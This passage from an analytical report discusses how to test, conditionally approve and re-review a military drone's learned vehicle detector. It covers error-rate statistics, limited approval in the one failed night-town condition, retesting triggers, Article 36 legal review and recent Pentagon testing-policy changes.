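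The assumptions that link the test result to the claim about service need as much scrutiny as the result itself. To conclude from a test with no false marks that the rate in service will be at most 1 per cent, the team has to assume that the test vehicles resemble local ones, that the encounters were independent, that nobody tuned the detector on the test footage, that the fielded software is the tested version, and that crews will fly the drone as the testers did. If a reviewer is 95 per cent sure of each assumption and they are unrelated, the chance that all five hold is $0.95^5$, or about 77 per cent. The test's 95 per cent confidence level doesn't account for that doubt.

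People who write an assurance case may also look only for evidence that supports it. In 2006 a British Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review found that the aircraft's safety case had missed the danger, partly because the people responsible for it assumed the Nimrod was safe anyway. A drone project can guard against this by paying someone outside the team to argue against deployment, and by listing the known gaps on the first page of the assurance case.

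### Three conditions passed and one failed

The drone project wants to be free to approve some conditions without the others, so it needs the stricter test for eight joint claims: 505 civilian encounters without a false mark and 49 armoured vehicles without a miss, in each condition. Suppose these are the results:

| Condition | False marks in 505 | Misses in 49 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Day, open terrain | 0 | 0 | Pass |
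| Day, built-up terrain | 0 | 0 | Pass |
| Night, open terrain | 0 | 0 | Pass |
| Night, built-up terrain | 13 | 0 | Fail |

Thirteen false marks in 505 encounters is a rate of 2.6 per cent, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of about 1.4 to 4.4 per cent. The whole interval is above the 1 per cent limit, so further tests of the same detector would only measure the failure more precisely. A single false mark would have been harder to interpret, because even a detector with a true rate of 0.1 per cent has a 40 per cent chance of making at least one in 505 encounters. In that case, a longer test, planned in advance, could be worthwhile.

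The developers could retrain the detector on more night footage from towns. But retraining can change its behaviour everywhere, so the new version would need all four tests again, covering 2,020 civilian encounters and 196 armoured vehicles. It would also need new test vehicles for towns at night, because the developers would have studied the 13 mistakes.

Refusing the drone altogether would deny troops a detector that works in three of the four conditions. Refusal may still be right if the unit operates mainly in towns at night, or if nobody can enforce a narrower approval.

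Limited approval is the best choice here if the project can enforce it. *Iterative Assessment for Military Artificial Intelligence (AI) Systems* (Kwik, 2025) notes that legal reviewers can attach conditions for commanders to build into rules of engagement or operating procedures. A written rule alone is weak, because a tired crew may not notice that the drone's camera has drifted from a field to a street. The software should therefore hide its marks on vehicles in built-up areas at night.

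That restriction has to follow the vehicle's position rather than the drone's. A drone flying over farmland at height $h$, with its camera pointing at an angle $\theta$ below the horizontal, sees a point on flat ground at a distance of:

$$R=\frac{h}{\tan\theta}$$

At a height of 100 metres, an angle of 5.7 degrees corresponds to a distance of about 1 kilometre. A 1-degree error in the measured angle shifts the calculated position by roughly 150 to 210 metres, enough to place a vehicle in a town when it is in a field, or the reverse. The project therefore needs a buffer around each town. It also has to define "night". If the darkest daytime test took place an hour before sunset, the night restriction should start then, because nobody has tested the detector at dusk.

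A runtime monitor can enforce these limits if the team has tested it too. The approval should also name the exact software version and expire on a fixed date, so that someone has to review the evidence again.

### Who judges, and what they need to see

The developer knows the detector best but has a reason to want it approved. The people who judge it need enough information to disagree.

| Role | Judgement | What that person must be able to see |
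|---|---|---|
| Developer | Is the detector ready for testing? | Training images, labels, generator version and settings |
| Data supplier | Are the images what the contract describes? | Labelling rules and examples of faults traced to its images |
| Independent tester | Do the claims hold? | The finished detector, the origin of all training data, the simulated conditions |
| Legal reviewer | Can forces use it lawfully, and within what limits? | Results by condition, pictures of the errors, known gaps |
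| Commander | Is it suitable for this operation? | Approved limits, typical mistakes, expected false marks in local traffic |

The developer and the data supplier should not see the held-out real test set. The commander needs to know that most of the system's marks may be wrong where armoured vehicles are rare, but doesn't need the training logs.

The supplier of a proprietary generator may refuse to reveal its code or training photographs. An independent tester can usually manage without the code, but has to know whether any test image was among those photographs. The supplier could let a trusted third party compare the training photographs with the test images. The third party should check for similar images as well as identical files, because cropping or compressing a photograph changes its cryptographic hash.

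If the supplier refuses that too, the tester can record the test footage after the supplier has frozen the generator and the developer has frozen the detector, which ensures that neither was trained on it. This doesn't reveal what the generator leaves out, so the contract should still require the supplier to list the vehicles, weather, angles and backgrounds the generator can produce, and to give notice of every new version.

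Each judgement also needs a named person who is accountable for it. According to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*, the presidential memorandum NSPM-11 places accountability at every level of command. In practice, that could mean each level relies on the one below. A commander who approves a particular use should be accountable for that decision, but not for a supplier's false statement about its data.

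### Changes that call for new tests

An approval applies to one version of a system in stated conditions. Directive 3000.09, in the passage that Kwik quotes, requires a new senior review for a variant of an approved autonomous weapon if changes to algorithms, missions, environments, targets or expected enemy countermeasures take it substantially outside the earlier approval. "Substantially" is open to interpretation, so a project should specify in the approval which changes will trigger a new review.

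| Change | Evidence that still applies | What to test again |
|---|---|---|
| Retrained weights | Records of the old data | Both error limits in every condition |
| New generator version, same detector | All tests on real images | Any result that relied on generated test images |
| New generator version, retrained detector | Little beyond the test method | The new dataset, then everything required after retraining |
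| New sensor | Tests of parts that don't use the images | Error limits, confidence scores and alarm thresholds on the new sensor's footage |
| New theatre | Results for similar vehicles, terrain and weather | Local civilian vehicles, terrain, weather and enemy decoys |

Small changes can matter too. If an engineer lowers the detector's confidence threshold from 0.6 to 0.5, it may mark more buses even though its weights stay the same.

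Full retesting limits how often a project can update. A team that retrained the drone's detector every week would need about 105,000 new civilian encounters a year. It could save effort by keeping the test footage secret and reusing it, but each reuse gives a bad version another chance to pass. If ten versions were exactly at the limit, each with an independent 5 per cent chance of passing, the chance that at least one would pass is about 40 per cent. The team could instead combine several updates into one release, replace part of the test set each time, and examine every vehicle on which the old and new versions disagree.

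### Legal review after deployment

Some faults come to light without any change to the system. Kwik imagines autonomous drones that kill several civilians over a month because a local clothing pattern, seen from one angle, causes a misclassification. Testers had checked typical local clothing, but not from that angle. A rule that requires a new review only after a modification would not apply, because the drones and the region are the same as before and only people's knowledge of the drones has changed.

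Kwik proposes iterative review, in which reviewers treat their approval as provisional, collect data from every deployment without waiting for complaints, and revise the conditions when they learn something new. In his example, they might ban the drones from regions where that clothing is common. He expects such a decision to take longer than that month, so commanders also have to share reports and act on them in the meantime.

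Sharing matters because a single unit sees too few errors to recognise a pattern. Suppose 20 platoons each survey 50 civilian vehicles, and an unknown fault raises the false-mark rate from 1 to 3 per cent. Each platoon would average 1.5 false marks instead of 0.5, a difference that is easy to dismiss as bad luck. Together they would average 30 instead of 10, and a total of 30 would almost never occur by chance if the rate were still 1 per cent.

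However, somebody has to find out what each marked vehicle really was. Kwik cites research by Hathaway and Khan, which found that the data in American post-attack assessments were often incomplete and that most assessments focused on whether the attack had achieved its military aim. Iterative review needs better records of civilian harm than these assessments provide.

Kwik presents his proposal as a recommendation, not as existing law. Article 36 covers a weapon only up to its adoption, and the wording does not easily support a duty to keep reviewing it afterwards.

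The same wording requires a state to reach a legal judgement before it adopts a weapon, so it can't field one with no idea whether its forces can use it lawfully and leave the answer to a later review in the field. The problem is greatest for systems that continue to learn after deployment. Periodic checks may be enough for a drone that learns only to save battery power, but if a drone can learn to attack different objects, the first sign of unlawful behaviour may be an unlawful attack. The greater the legal risk from what a system can learn, the more its reviewers have to establish beforehand. A state could reduce that risk by freezing the part that recognises targets and letting only the route planner adapt.

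National rules differ on what prompts a new review. According to the policies Kwik cites, Britain reviews weapons at key points in procurement and again after any change in use or capability. Australia reviews modifications to existing weapons. Belgium requires a new evaluation if relevant information becomes available after the first one. In the clothing example, only the Belgian rule clearly applies, and it is the best of the three for systems that learned from data. Few states publish enough about their reviews to show how well they follow their own rules.

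### The American push for speed

On 27 May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered cuts to DOT&E, the Pentagon's operational test office. The Department of Defense's *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* (2025) limited the office to 30 civilian posts and 15 military personnel and gave it a week to end contractor support. Hegseth cited an internal review that had found redundant functions not required by law, and said the cuts would save more than $300 million a year.

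Reports of the office's earlier size differ. A critical letter from members of Congress, published by the Office of Senator Warren (2026), cites an audit that counted 126 authorised civilian positions. Military Times' *Hegseth directs reorg of Pentagon testing office, appoints new leader* (2025) puts the total staff at 94. Vacant posts may explain part of the difference.

The audit, *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026), is by the Government Accountability Office, which investigates federal spending for Congress. It found that the reorganisation streamlined some processes but left staff with too much work and without the expertise to oversee some programmes. According to the congressional letter, the testing office's oversight list shrank from 265 programmes to 173, and its staff lost access for about two months to test data managed by an outside institute. Military Times' *Pentagon’s push to field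 weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026) reports that the list included only 15 of roughly 110 programmes on one fast-track purchasing route.

These figures show a loss of capacity, but not that a faulty weapon has reached troops because of it. Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026) likewise describes this as a risk. But with fewer people looking, such a fault would also be harder to find.

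Hegseth's memorandum of 28 September 2026 on counter-drone systems puts pressure on the people who approve weapons. It would cover a counter-drone weapon with a learned detector, though it isn't specifically about AI. According to a department release reprinted by The St Kitts Nevis Observer, officials must treat delay as an operational risk and use relevant earlier approvals and test data. They can give interim approval when tests show low or manageable risk. The policy also sets the 10-day target for legal reviews and bars the services from repeating a safety review for the same system, configuration and use unless a material change creates a new risk.

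Much of this is reasonable, because a second service gains little by repeating a good test of an identical system in identical conditions. But for a learned detector, "configuration" has to include the weights and "use" the place. A test at a desert base doesn't show that the detector can tell drones from seagulls at a naval base. The 10-day target is also less strict than it sounds if reviewers can count results for every condition as necessary information, because the 10 days start only once they have that information.

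The incentives are more worrying, because an official with doubts may find it easier to approve a request than to reject it. ExecutiveGov reports that anyone who rejects one must sign an explanation and send it to Joint Interagency Task Force 401, which leads the Pentagon's counter-drone work. *Hegseth issues new directive to hasten U.S. military’s counter-drone pursuits* (Vincent, 2026) reports that the task force will also store shared technical data, hazard assessments and approved safeguards. These records could improve decisions, and they will be much more useful if they include failed tests and software versions.

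According to Vincent (2026), in *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*, a corrected copy of the memorandum, dated 5 November, removed a deputy general counsel's role in helping to coordinate a review before fielding. Completed legal reviews now go to the Pentagon's general counsel through the task force's own legal adviser. Officials must record any delay or denial as a "risk of inaction". The Department of War Office of Inspector General's *Evaluation of the Military Services’ Implementation of Joint Interagency Task Force 401* (2026), which began in April, may show how well the services follow the task force's guidance on testing.

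Project Agincourt, which Hegseth announced on 30 September, is meant to create an Autonomous Warfare Command and combine the military's scattered drone efforts. Vincent (2026) reports in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* that the Pentagon plans to nominate a commander by 7 January 2027 and reach initial capability by 1 October.

According to MeriTalk, the project's leaders said in a letter of 19 October that they would use "competitions, exercises and combat performance" to decide which systems to expand and which to cut. They also promised not to declare systems "ready on paper". But a competition usually shows which system performed best, and the best entrant can still exceed its limit for false marks.

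It is also unclear how independent the testing will be. National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt* says to watch the project's lead office for technology development and developmental testing, and a joint task force for operational testing, training and deployment. A similar command proposed in the Senate would have its own operational test authority. In each case, the organisation that wants to field a system would also help judge it, leaving much of the outside scrutiny to the reduced DOT&E.

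### Whether delay costs more lives than error

One argument for deploying quickly is the pace of the war in Ukraine. Ryan's *Project Agincourt and the New US Autonomous Warfare Command* quotes Robert Brovdi, commander of Ukraine's drone forces, as saying that new drone technology can appear before the military has finished buying the previous generation. After a year of testing, the military could approve a machine that is already obsolete, and soldiers who might have used it would have spent that year scouting on foot. Steckler's *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment study that uses autonomous drones as its example, warns that the changes needed to use AI well may come too late if they begin only after a major war has started.

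Combat also provides conditions that test ranges lack, including a real enemy using decoys and jamming. But it reveals some failures much more readily than others. A crew knows at once when its drone loses the radio link. If artillery destroys a bus at night that was wrongly marked as a target, the crew may never learn that it was a bus, and the attack may be recorded as a success. Using a system in combat also exposes soldiers and civilians to the risk of error, and the civilians have no say in whether it is used.

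Suppose another month of tests has a 20 per cent chance of exposing a fault that would otherwise kill ten people before anyone noticed it. The tests would save two lives on average, so they are worth the delay only if fewer than two soldiers would die that month for lack of the system. People running real projects rarely know these numbers, and comparing totals obscures the fact that soldiers benefit from faster deployment while civilians may die from an error.

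Less testing may not even speed up adoption. Schmidt and Guertin (2025), in *The Pentagon's Software Revolution and Its Testing Dilemma*, argue that commanders hesitate to rely on systems whose limits they don't know. Both men used to run DOT&E, so they have reason to defend it, but Steckler also wants testing "modernized, not eliminated" because trust will determine how widely forces use AI. An earlier GAO report found that leading companies bring complex products to market quickly by testing them repeatedly during development. War on the Rocks' *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* calls "test now, deploy forever" obsolete for generative models because they change constantly. The same argument applies to a detector that developers keep retraining.

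For the reconnaissance drone, limited approval avoids much of the conflict. Troops can use it now in the three conditions it passed. In towns at night, the detector can run without showing its marks to anyone while the drone records the footage. If analysts can identify 40 civilian vehicles a night, they will reach 505 encounters in 13 nights. The developers can retrain the detector on some of that footage, and the tester can keep footage from other streets and nights for the next test.
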